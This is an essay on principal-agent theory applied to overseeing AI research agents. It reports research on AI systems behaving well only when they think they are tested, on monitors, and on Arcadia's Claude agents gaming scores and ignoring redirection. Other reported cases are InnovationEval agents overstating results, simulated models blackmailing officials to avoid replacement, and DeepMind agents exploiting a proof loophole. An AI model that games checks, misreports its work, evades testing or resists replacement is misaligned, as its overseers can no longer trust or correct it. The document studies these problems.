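Questions with known answers show whether any of these remedies has worked. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted errors and their misses are independent, about four errors should get past both, so the second reviewer catches about 16 that the first missed. If 15 errors get past both, the second catches only five. Kohli's estimates of the effective number stabilized after about 200 questions.

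Known answers are less useful for improving a panel. Kohli's panel was compared with an independent one, and various ways of weighting the judges, including some that used the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to correct the models' general tendency to guess too high or too low. With this correction, a team of thirty copies had an error 4.3% smaller than a single copy's, compared with 1.5% smaller without it. The correction did not remove the mistakes specific to each question.

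A buyer who can afford only a few outside checks also has to decide where to use them. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) analyzes this choice for nine AI workers voting on a yes-or-no question. Normally, each worker is wrong 20% of the time and the majority is wrong only 2% of the time. In one case out of ten, something such as a faulty document misleads all the workers at once, and each is wrong 80% of the time. The majority is nearly always wrong in those cases, which raises its overall error rate to 11.6%.

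Checking the closest votes lowers the error rate to 7.9%, compared with 9.1% for the same number of random checks. But if the faulty document misleads each worker 90% of the time, checking close votes leaves a higher error rate than checking at random (10.0% against 9.4%), because nine workers who have all read the same faulty document seldom split five to four. The buyer should therefore send some of the unanimous verdicts to the outside checker as well.

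## Reputation, liability and the threat of dismissal

Outside checks are expensive, so principals also try to give experts reasons to be careful when nobody is checking. A hospital's managers may know nothing about surgery, but they can ask for a surgeon's licence and past results. The surgeon knows that patients can sue after a botched operation and that a regulator can withdraw the licence. These safeguards depend on somebody eventually noticing bad work.

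### When honesty pays

Suppose an expert earns w dollars a year more than they could earn elsewhere, and would lose this premium if the principal caught them cheating. If the expert values each year's income at a fraction δ of the previous year's, the future premiums are worth

L = wδ/(1 − δ)

Let g be the gain from cheating once and p the chance of detection. The fear of losing future income outweighs the gain when

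pL > g

With a premium of $40,000 and δ at 0.9, L is $360,000. If the principal catches one cheat in ten, cheating costs the expert $36,000 on average, so the expert should refuse a bribe of $30,000 but not one of $50,000. Doubling the chance of detection would deter the expert from taking either. An expert who will retire in two years has only $68,400 to lose, and would still gain from taking either bribe at the higher chance of detection.

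The threat of dismissal works only if the expert could not quickly find an equally good job, which is one reason to pay experts more than the minimum. A licence helps because it is hard to get and losing it closes off other jobs in the field. Liability adds damages, D, to the loss, so the condition becomes p(L + D) > g. In principle, high damages can make up for a low chance of detection, but the expert's assets limit how much they can pay.

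Honest work sometimes fails too, so a principal may also dismiss honest experts. If that happens with probability q, honesty reduces the expert's expected loss by only (p − q)L. With p at 20% and q at 15%, the reduction is $18,000, compared with $72,000 if honest experts were never dismissed. The threat of dismissal is therefore much weaker when the principal cannot tell fraud from bad luck.

### A laboratory market for credence goods

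*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested several protections for buyers who cannot judge what they need. In the experiment, 936 students traded for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be small or large, and only the seller could find out which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A buyer received 10 points if the treatment worked, and paid the seller's price either way. Sellers could undertreat a large problem, overtreat a small one, or provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

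Under liability, sellers had to fix the problem. Under verifiability, they could charge only for the treatment they provided. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and with competition, buyers could choose among four sellers after seeing their prices.

| Protection | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Large problems undertreated | Overcharging for small problems |
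|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 62% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 79% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% | 62% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | 92% | Impossible | 70% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference. It raised the average price from 7.1 to 7.8 points, but buyers' average earnings doubled. Without any protection, buyers earned 1.0 point per round, less than the 1.6 they would have got by staying out of the market.

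In theory, verifiability should have worked just as well. A seller who charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one earns 4 either way and has no reason to lie. But sellers chose equal-profit prices only about 4% of the time.

Reputation on its own brought sellers more customers and reduced overcharging, but it did not reduce undertreatment, and its effect on total gains was not statistically significant. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that buyers may have become too trusting, and point out that cheating often stayed hidden. A buyer whose large problem was left unfixed knew the seller had cheated, but an overcharged buyer, like the driver with the new gearbox, never found out. In similar experiments where buyers always discovered poor quality, reputation had a much larger effect.

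The fixed number of rounds is another reason to expect little from reputation. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) explains that a selfish seller has no reputation to protect in round 16, the last. If buyers expect cheating in that round, the seller has no reason to behave well in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Real people are less consistently selfish, and 27% of the sellers provided the right treatment in every round even without any protection.

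Liability was unrealistically strong in this experiment, because the rules made undertreatment impossible. In real life, a patient has to prove undertreatment. Dulleck and colleagues note that a court may be unable to measure whether a treatment worked, and that the result may depend partly on the patient. They add that experts who are unsure of the diagnosis and fear a lawsuit may overtreat. A researcher who was liable for every wrong conclusion might similarly avoid difficult questions.

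### Punishing fraud but tolerating failure

The threat of dismissal can make honest researchers too cautious. In a 2011 study, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports people for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The standard NIH grant supports a particular project, and renewal depends more on early results. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than NIH-funded scientists with similar early careers. They also produced more flops, as one would expect if they took more risks.

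The Institute also gives its scientists more money and tries to pick future stars. The study compared people with similar records, but it could not completely rule out that the Institute had simply chosen well. A principal who funds people also still needs expert advice to choose them and to decide whether to renew their funding.

A funder who tolerates failure still has to deter fraud, which is the purpose of NIH's misconduct office. According to Guston's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Philip Handler, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, told Congress that misconduct would never be a problem because scientists policed themselves in "an effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode". Representative John Dingell was not convinced, and his pressure led NIH to create the office, now called the Office of Research Integrity. At first the office could conduct its own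 investigations, but it had lost that power by 2000.

In Guston's view, the office helped to end the reliance on trust. It employs lawyers and educators as well as scientists, and it reassures politicians who might otherwise interfere directly in research. An investigator can check whether an experiment took place, or whether two figures show the same image, without deciding whether the research was worth doing. US rules also exclude honest error from the definition of misconduct. This helps to keep q low, so researchers can fear punishment for fraud without fearing it for a failed experiment.

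### The dispute over AI and agency failure

In 2019 Paul Christiano described how people might gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals and accumulate influence. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this predicts an enormous agency failure, which the economic literature gives little reason to expect. Agents can earn "agency rents", meaning pay above what the principal would have to offer if it could see what they know and do. Agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, when outcomes are noisier, and when agents are harder to replace or can coordinate more easily. But Hanson knows of no finding that smarter agents make these problems worse, other things being equal. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses they predict are usually modest.

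Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers and doubts that the child would be better off with less capable ones. Hanson claims only that people who think AI is a radical exception should have to make the case, not that he has proved AI is safe.

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong answered that ministers and guardians have often overthrown child monarchs. Richard III took the English throne from the young Edward V, whom he was supposed to protect, and probably had him killed. Business agents rarely go so far because courts and rivals would punish them. Armstrong concludes that Hanson's argument depends on institutions that can detect and punish abuse by powerful AI systems, and that nobody should count on having them.

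A few examples of deposed child rulers are weak evidence about how often this happens. One reader replied that the useful comparison is between how often advisers overthrow child rulers and how often they overthrow adult ones. Another made what seems a better objection to Hanson, that we cannot learn what happens as agents become smarter from a model in which every agent is perfectly rational.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the principal-agent literature in 2020, consulted several economists, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that contracts are enforceable and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Stories about AI accidents usually begin with an action that nobody foresaw, so these models exclude the danger by assumption. Carlier and Davidson also argue that Christiano's scenario does not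 need unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents and later use the accumulated influence against people, which the models do not study.

Carlier and Davidson expect that if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they would soon notice and stop using them. A reader objected that this assumes part of what is in dispute. Hanson replied that critics can accuse any theory of unrealistic assumptions, and that human principals are also often unaware of what their agents might do.

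Hanson is right that a prediction of catastrophe needs its own argument. But the literature has hardly studied smarter agents, so it offers little reassurance about them. Hanson's list of difficulties also has mixed implications. Cheap copies make an AI agent easy to replace, which should reduce its rents, but copies of the same model may find it easier to coordinate.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models a principal who knows neither what an AI agent wants nor what it can do. The agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. In one example, the principal tests the agent and then decides how much freedom to give it. If more capable agents have aims closer to the principal's, the principal gives the most freedom to those that perform best. Agents then have no reason to underperform, and the principal does as well as if it knew everything about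 them. If more capable agents have aims further from the principal's, the principal would like to restrict them most, so they pretend to be weak. Testing is then useless, and the best policy is to set the same limits for every agent.

In this model, the danger from smarter agents depends on whether their aims get better or worse as their abilities grow, which cannot be determined from theory.

### What an AI researcher has to lose

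An AI researcher has no salary, savings or licence to lose. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software agents cannot face the financial and even criminal penalties that human agents can. An AI system also lacks a single lasting identity. If one of a thousand copies fabricates a result, the principal could shut down that copy, all of them or none. The developer may replace the model within months anyway, and one version's good record may be weak evidence of how the next will perform.

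*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law should be able to trace an AI agent to the people responsible for it, and will sometimes also need to hold the agent itself accountable. The paper assumes that AI agents will have goals of their own. A penalty could deter such an agent only by threatening something it wants.

The company that supplies the AI does have property and a reputation. Liability gives it a reason to test its systems, but the company cannot pay more than it is worth. A company worth $10 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage would pay for at most 1% of it.

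Erlei and Meub ran the credence goods market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as every buyer and seller. They gave some sellers a one-sentence objective and others none. The table shows how often sellers undertreated large problems when they faced competition but neither liability nor verifiability. The figures for people come from the 2011 experiment.

| Sellers | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
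| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated objective | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise the joint payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% |

A sentence of instructions made far more difference than reputation did, partly because the AI buyers chose mainly by price and often went back to sellers who had cheated them. In one-round markets with liability, every AI buyer traded, just as AI buyers had in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025). Erlei and Meub report that the earlier study also found that fair-minded human experts could win business from selfish ones by delegating their decisions to an AI agent with a published objective. Published instructions could therefore serve as a kind of credential if buyers can verify that the agent uses them.

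The experiment used a single model, now well behind the best, and told it to act as a participant in a game. An AI agent that cheats other players for points might not fabricate research results. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a mechanism that disciplines people will also discipline AI agents.

Threatening an AI system with replacement might even do harm. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) cite simulations in which models sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Using terms from agency theory, they call it moral hazard when a system secretly works against its principal, and adverse selection when it feigns good behaviour to get deployed. They suggest adapting reputation, screening and audits to AI agents, but leave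 open how.

### What the principal gains

Unlike an employer, the principal of an AI researcher can also offer the same temptation to a thousand identical copies of it. If none of them cheats, the principal can be 95% confident that the system would cheat less than 0.3% of the time in that situation. An employer who kept offering an accountant the same fake bribe would soon stop learning anything, because the accountant would remember the earlier offers.

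Large numbers of tests can also make up for weak penalties. Suppose that there are n tests for every real task, and that the system cannot tell which is which. Cheating gains it g on a real task and costs it L in a test. On average, cheating pays only if

g > nL

If the system gains 100 by cheating and loses 1 by getting caught, the principal needs just over 100 tests per real task to deter it. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes a more general result by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen: with enough tests, a misaligned system either reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection. The result holds only if the AI forgets earlier tests and doesn't know which tasks are real. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise treats both conditions as essential to effective testing.

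A system that recognises tests can defeat this method. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyses a misaligned AI that expects deployment to bring clear proof that it has been deployed, such as an event that testers could not have staged. The AI assumes that it is probably in a test and behaves perfectly until that proof appears, after which it can cheat safely. Adding more tests would not help, because the AI would pass them all. Bergemann and colleagues leave this kind of test recognition to future work.

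The principal's other advantages do not all fail in the same way.

| Advantage | What remains if the system recognises tests |
|---|---|
| Repeated tests on identical copies | Possibly nothing, since every copy may behave well in every test |
| Complete logs of real work | Evidence of any misconduct that leaves a trace, if someone reads the logs |
| Retraining | A way to correct known faults, though training on tests alone may teach good behaviour only in tests |
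| Some view of internal states | Possible signs that the system has recognised a test or is hiding something |

Internal states could be especially useful, because the principal would not have to rely on the system's statements or behavior. But researchers need known cases of deception to check that they are reading those states correctly. If these cases come only from staged tests, the method may miss deception in real work.

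Auditing real work avoids much of the problem. A principal can choose finished projects at random and have someone rerun the experiments, so the system gains nothing by recognising artificial tests. Suppose the principal audits 5% of projects and each audit catches 80% of fabrications. A single fabrication has a 4% chance of being caught, but after 50 the chance of catching at least one is 87%. One confirmed case would give the principal reason to suspect every copy of the model and to use the logs to recheck all the work those copies had done.

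A clean record on audited projects supports giving the system more work of the same kind, but not trusting it with everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the agent's values are almost identical to its own. Random audits also do little against a single irreversible act, because the principal would discover it too late.

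## When AI researchers produce more than people can read

Auditors need time to read the work. A professor can read everything a doctoral student writes, but a handful of AI agents can produce more overnight than the professor could read in two weeks.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI does and how well people oversee it. Anthropic rates tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4 AI "leads", meaning it does most of the task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's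 AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none had reached level 5.

Anthropic had Claude study how staff carried out about 15,000 tasks from its July records, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels. Copies of a model tend to share mistakes, so the exact percentage is less trustworthy than the large increase. Other companies report something similar. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

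People still make most of the decisions about direction. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, the agents also propose and test their own ideas. But people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, much as a research agency does.

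People who see few results have difficulty judging them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. This may be a good use of the reviewers' time if the monitors rank the transcripts well, but much of the real authority then lies with the monitors, as it does with an overloaded principal's subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model.

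The amount to read will probably keep growing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

### Two hundred submissions in sixteen hours

Arcadia Impact, an organisation that works on AI safety, had teams of four to six Claude agents do alignment research and then studied the records. The agents received a task and a description of how their work would be scored. Each submission contained a hypothesis and a result, received a score on a hidden test and appeared on a leaderboard that all the agents could see. A run usually lasted about 16 hours and produced about 200 submissions. A person who spent half an hour on each would need about 100 hours to read them all,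 about six times as long as the agents took to produce them.

In one task, the agents had to teach a model made-up groups of concepts, such as the colour red, a dog and a triangle, so that it could supply a missing member of a group. The scores rose steadily. The researcher in charge knew the task well and reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work.

Arcadia also checked on agents by copying their conversations partway through the run and asking each copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without competition. These "check-ins" showed that three agents had each spent part of the run chasing the score in ways the researcher had not intended. One had made more than ten submissions in a row hoping for a lucky result, and admitted that the competition was the reason.

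This did little harm to the run as a whole, and the agents had not hidden it. The researcher could have found it in the records but had no reason to look. Arcadia suspects that researchers who already have an impression of a run will ask an AI assistant to search the records for what they expect to find.

The records also get harder to read as a run goes on. Arcadia's researchers say that agents always seem to drift into dense private jargon, until it is hard to tell what they are doing. A reader who joins late may therefore need more than half an hour for each submission.

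A more open-ended task went much worse. The agents had to gather evidence and write an article arguing that Claude's opinions had spread among AI safety researchers, and AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, little had changed except the article's wording and sentence order. The agents had noticed that the judges' scores varied by chance, and they spent most of their effort exploiting this.

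The researchers tried to redirect the agents during the run by asking them to try new things, changing how the score was calculated, and giving them a draft written by a human researcher. Each time, the agents soon went back to chasing lucky scores. Their original instructions were to maximise the score, and they gave those instructions priority over the later ones. Someone who wants to redirect such a team may have to withdraw the original instruction instead of adding a new one.

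Arcadia then repeated the task with a different Claude model, a different number of agents, more time and no interventions. The second team failed in the same way. Both teams based their argument on the same unusual evidence, Claude's share of the contributions to a software package for testing AI, although nobody had suggested it. A funder who gives a failed project to a new group of people can expect a fairly fresh attempt, but a new group of agents may only repeat the first attempt. This also makes failures predictable, so a short trial run may show what would go wrong in a long one.

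The researcher also misjudged the second attempt, this time by writing it off completely when the check-ins showed some real work. One agent restarted without its memory of the contest and began collecting data from an online forum, until it lost first place and went back to trying to raise its score. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Zaharia, 2026) found that research agents become anchored to their own past attempts. Periodically wiping a team's memory and restarting it from its best result improved performance by up to 15% over agents working in parallel and by up to 39% over a single agent.

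Arcadia chose these runs as illustrations, so they do not show how often agents behave this way. Agents could also lie during a check-in. Telling the agents which conclusion to argue for may have suggested that misrepresentation was acceptable.

### What agents report about their own results

InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, measures whether agents can make a discovery comparable to one people have made. Owen and Bye (2026) describe its first use in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the models' results with those of a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In that paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

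Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and after adjusting for that, the figure was 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

The agents' reports made the work look better than it was. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which let chance improve their scores, and had noted in their records that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports described the new mechanisms in detail, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. According to Owen and Bye, the reports were not directly untrue, but a person would still have to check every result carefully, which cancels much of the benefit of delegating the research.

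Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, also fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the paper's method without attribution. So the difficulty lies in carrying out ideas as well as having them.

InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, and a published success is a demanding standard, since many human teams with the same computing budget would also have found nothing worth publishing. But another test had a similar result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

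Agents do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on eight fixed problems in AI research while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best human expert on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

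Agents can also correct themselves. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them, so other people can check a number without trusting the agent that reported it. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. However, the agents produced few new ideas, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that they still needed human guidance.

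### How honest work could add up to a false verdict

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue that AI research could mislead people badly even if no agent were trying to sabotage it. They criticise a plan in which each generation of AI helps to study the next. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps to assess its successor.

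Researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful AI system would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they measure something else, such as honesty in a staged test, and then judge what the result implies about real use. That judgement may be wrong in any individual study, and if people are systematically bad at it, agents that learn from their feedback will be bad at it too.

The assessment can also be wrong even when every study is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer starts with a 20% chance that a new system is scheming, and the system passes ten tests, one from each paper. A safe system would always pass, and each paper correctly states that a scheming system has a 55% chance of passing its test. If the developer treats the tests as independent despite their shared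 theory, it calculates that a scheming system would pass all ten only 0.25% of the time, and lowers its estimate of the chance of scheming from 20% to about 0.06%.

But suppose the 55% is an average over two cases. There is a 90% chance that the theory is right, in which case a scheming system passes each test half the time. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes every test. Overall, a scheming system would pass all ten tests about 10% of the time, so the risk is about 2.5%, nearly 40 times what the developer calculated. A hundred more tests based on the same theory would hardly lower the risk. A reviewer could check each of the ten papers and find nothing to correct.

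Human researchers make both kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI researchers to be harder to spot. Some will be mistakes that a human would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. A reviewer might not think to look for this. Shared blind spots and training on human approval hide other errors. A larger number of studies also has more hidden connections, and hurried reviewers catch fewer mistakes. Eventually the agents may rely on arguments that people cannot follow. They may also design the measures that other agents use, so a flawed measure would affect every later study that uses it.

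An agent could pick the few most important studies for people to read, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, which would show whether they had left anything out. People could read the new studies more easily, but a mistake that ran through all the original work could survive in them.

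Arcadia's runs support the point about volume. They are weaker evidence for errors that people cannot recognise, because the researchers understood the gaming as soon as a check-in drew attention to it. The runs did not test the problem of combining results, since no agent had to give a verdict on a large body of research.

Combining results is already difficult for people. METR writes that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so both its own researchers and Anthropic's were considerably uncertain, and they said so openly. A team that noticed only one interpretation would have reached a firmer conclusion from the same evidence.

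### Automating the testable work first

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because some research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. The easiest is work that people judge by a measured score, followed by the experiments and mathematics of "normal science". The hardest is "conceptual research", where people can only argue. Work that took a lot of thought can still count as normal science. Relativity does, although it was a huge conceptual advance, because Einstein's theory made predictions that others could test.

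A lot of alignment research is normal science in this sense. For example, researchers have trained models on insecure code and found that the models began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Carlsmith points out that such work has advantages over biology because researchers can look inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed.

Carlsmith would automate this testable research first and use large amounts of it to improve the evaluation of everything else. Agents could test debate on a large scale, or plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of assistance help people notice them. They could also train a model on data from before a certain date and test its forecasts against what happened afterwards. Carlsmith denies that the plan is circular. He argues that people might build an AI system that can do conceptual research without first doing a lot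 of it themselves, just as they might build one that can do physics without first doing a lot of physics.

Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, since companies that want AI to cure diseases or design products face similar evaluation problems. But he warns that their solutions may arrive too late. He also accepts that a safety verdict is partly conceptual, because somebody has to fit many kinds of evidence together.

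The two sides therefore agree about which step is hardest but disagree about how well success on testable questions predicts success on untestable ones. Carlsmith is willing to extrapolate from one to the other, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task nobody can evaluate.

The runs broadly fit Carlsmith's ordering. Arcadia's agents made real progress on the task with a measurable result and almost none on the article. But a score can also distract agents from the purpose of the research, and Arcadia reports that its best runs have generally been those in which agents did not focus on raising it.

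InnovationEval is evidence for both sides. Its agents exaggerated their results even in testable research. The researchers discovered this because they could read the transcripts and compare the methods, but they would have had no such comparison in conceptual research. The plan also needs agents that match the best human experts across empirical research. In 2026, agents seem to have passed experts at designing experiments for a given problem, and they have reduced measurable alignment failures in Anthropic's experiments, but they remain weak at finding new ideas. For now, a developer could still have people choose the questions and agents run the tests of debate or planted errors, which would not require new ideas from the agents.

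### When correction comes too late

Human funders have survived many poor judgements about individual projects. Suppose an agency pays for 100 studies and 30 reach false conclusions. Other scientists try to build on those 30, some of these attempts fail, and eventually somebody goes back and finds the mistakes. The agency loses money and time, but its officials never had to know in advance which 30 would be wrong.

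This can take a long time, as it did with the aether. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 published experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had found statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Some of the doubtful findings had circulated for years, though most could do only limited damage in that time.

AI companies can also recover from many of their mistakes. Carlsmith says that if a training run fails because of a bad idea, the developer tries again. If a mistaken safety verdict leads to the release of a harmful system, however, later work might show what went wrong but could not undo the release.

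The time available to find errors matters as much as the quality of the research. Suppose later work exposes a tenth of the remaining errors each month. If the developer must decide on a release after twelve months, 72% of the errors will have come to light. If development doubles in speed and the decision comes after six months, only 47% will have. Checking may also speed up, especially when agents can rerun each other's code, as they could in the 936-agent experiment. But it will not speed up much for errors that appear only after people have used a system for months.

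Faster agents also leave people less time to react. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, and people read the complaints only afterwards. The delay did no lasting harm because the experiment took place in an isolated system.

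A developer with too much to read can therefore prioritize results that support irreversible decisions. If an unread result only determines which experiment comes next, that experiment may expose any mistake. But a finding that guided an experiment in March may help justify releasing a system in September, and by then hundreds of other studies may depend on it. The developer therefore needs to record which results each conclusion depends on and check them again before acting on that conclusion.
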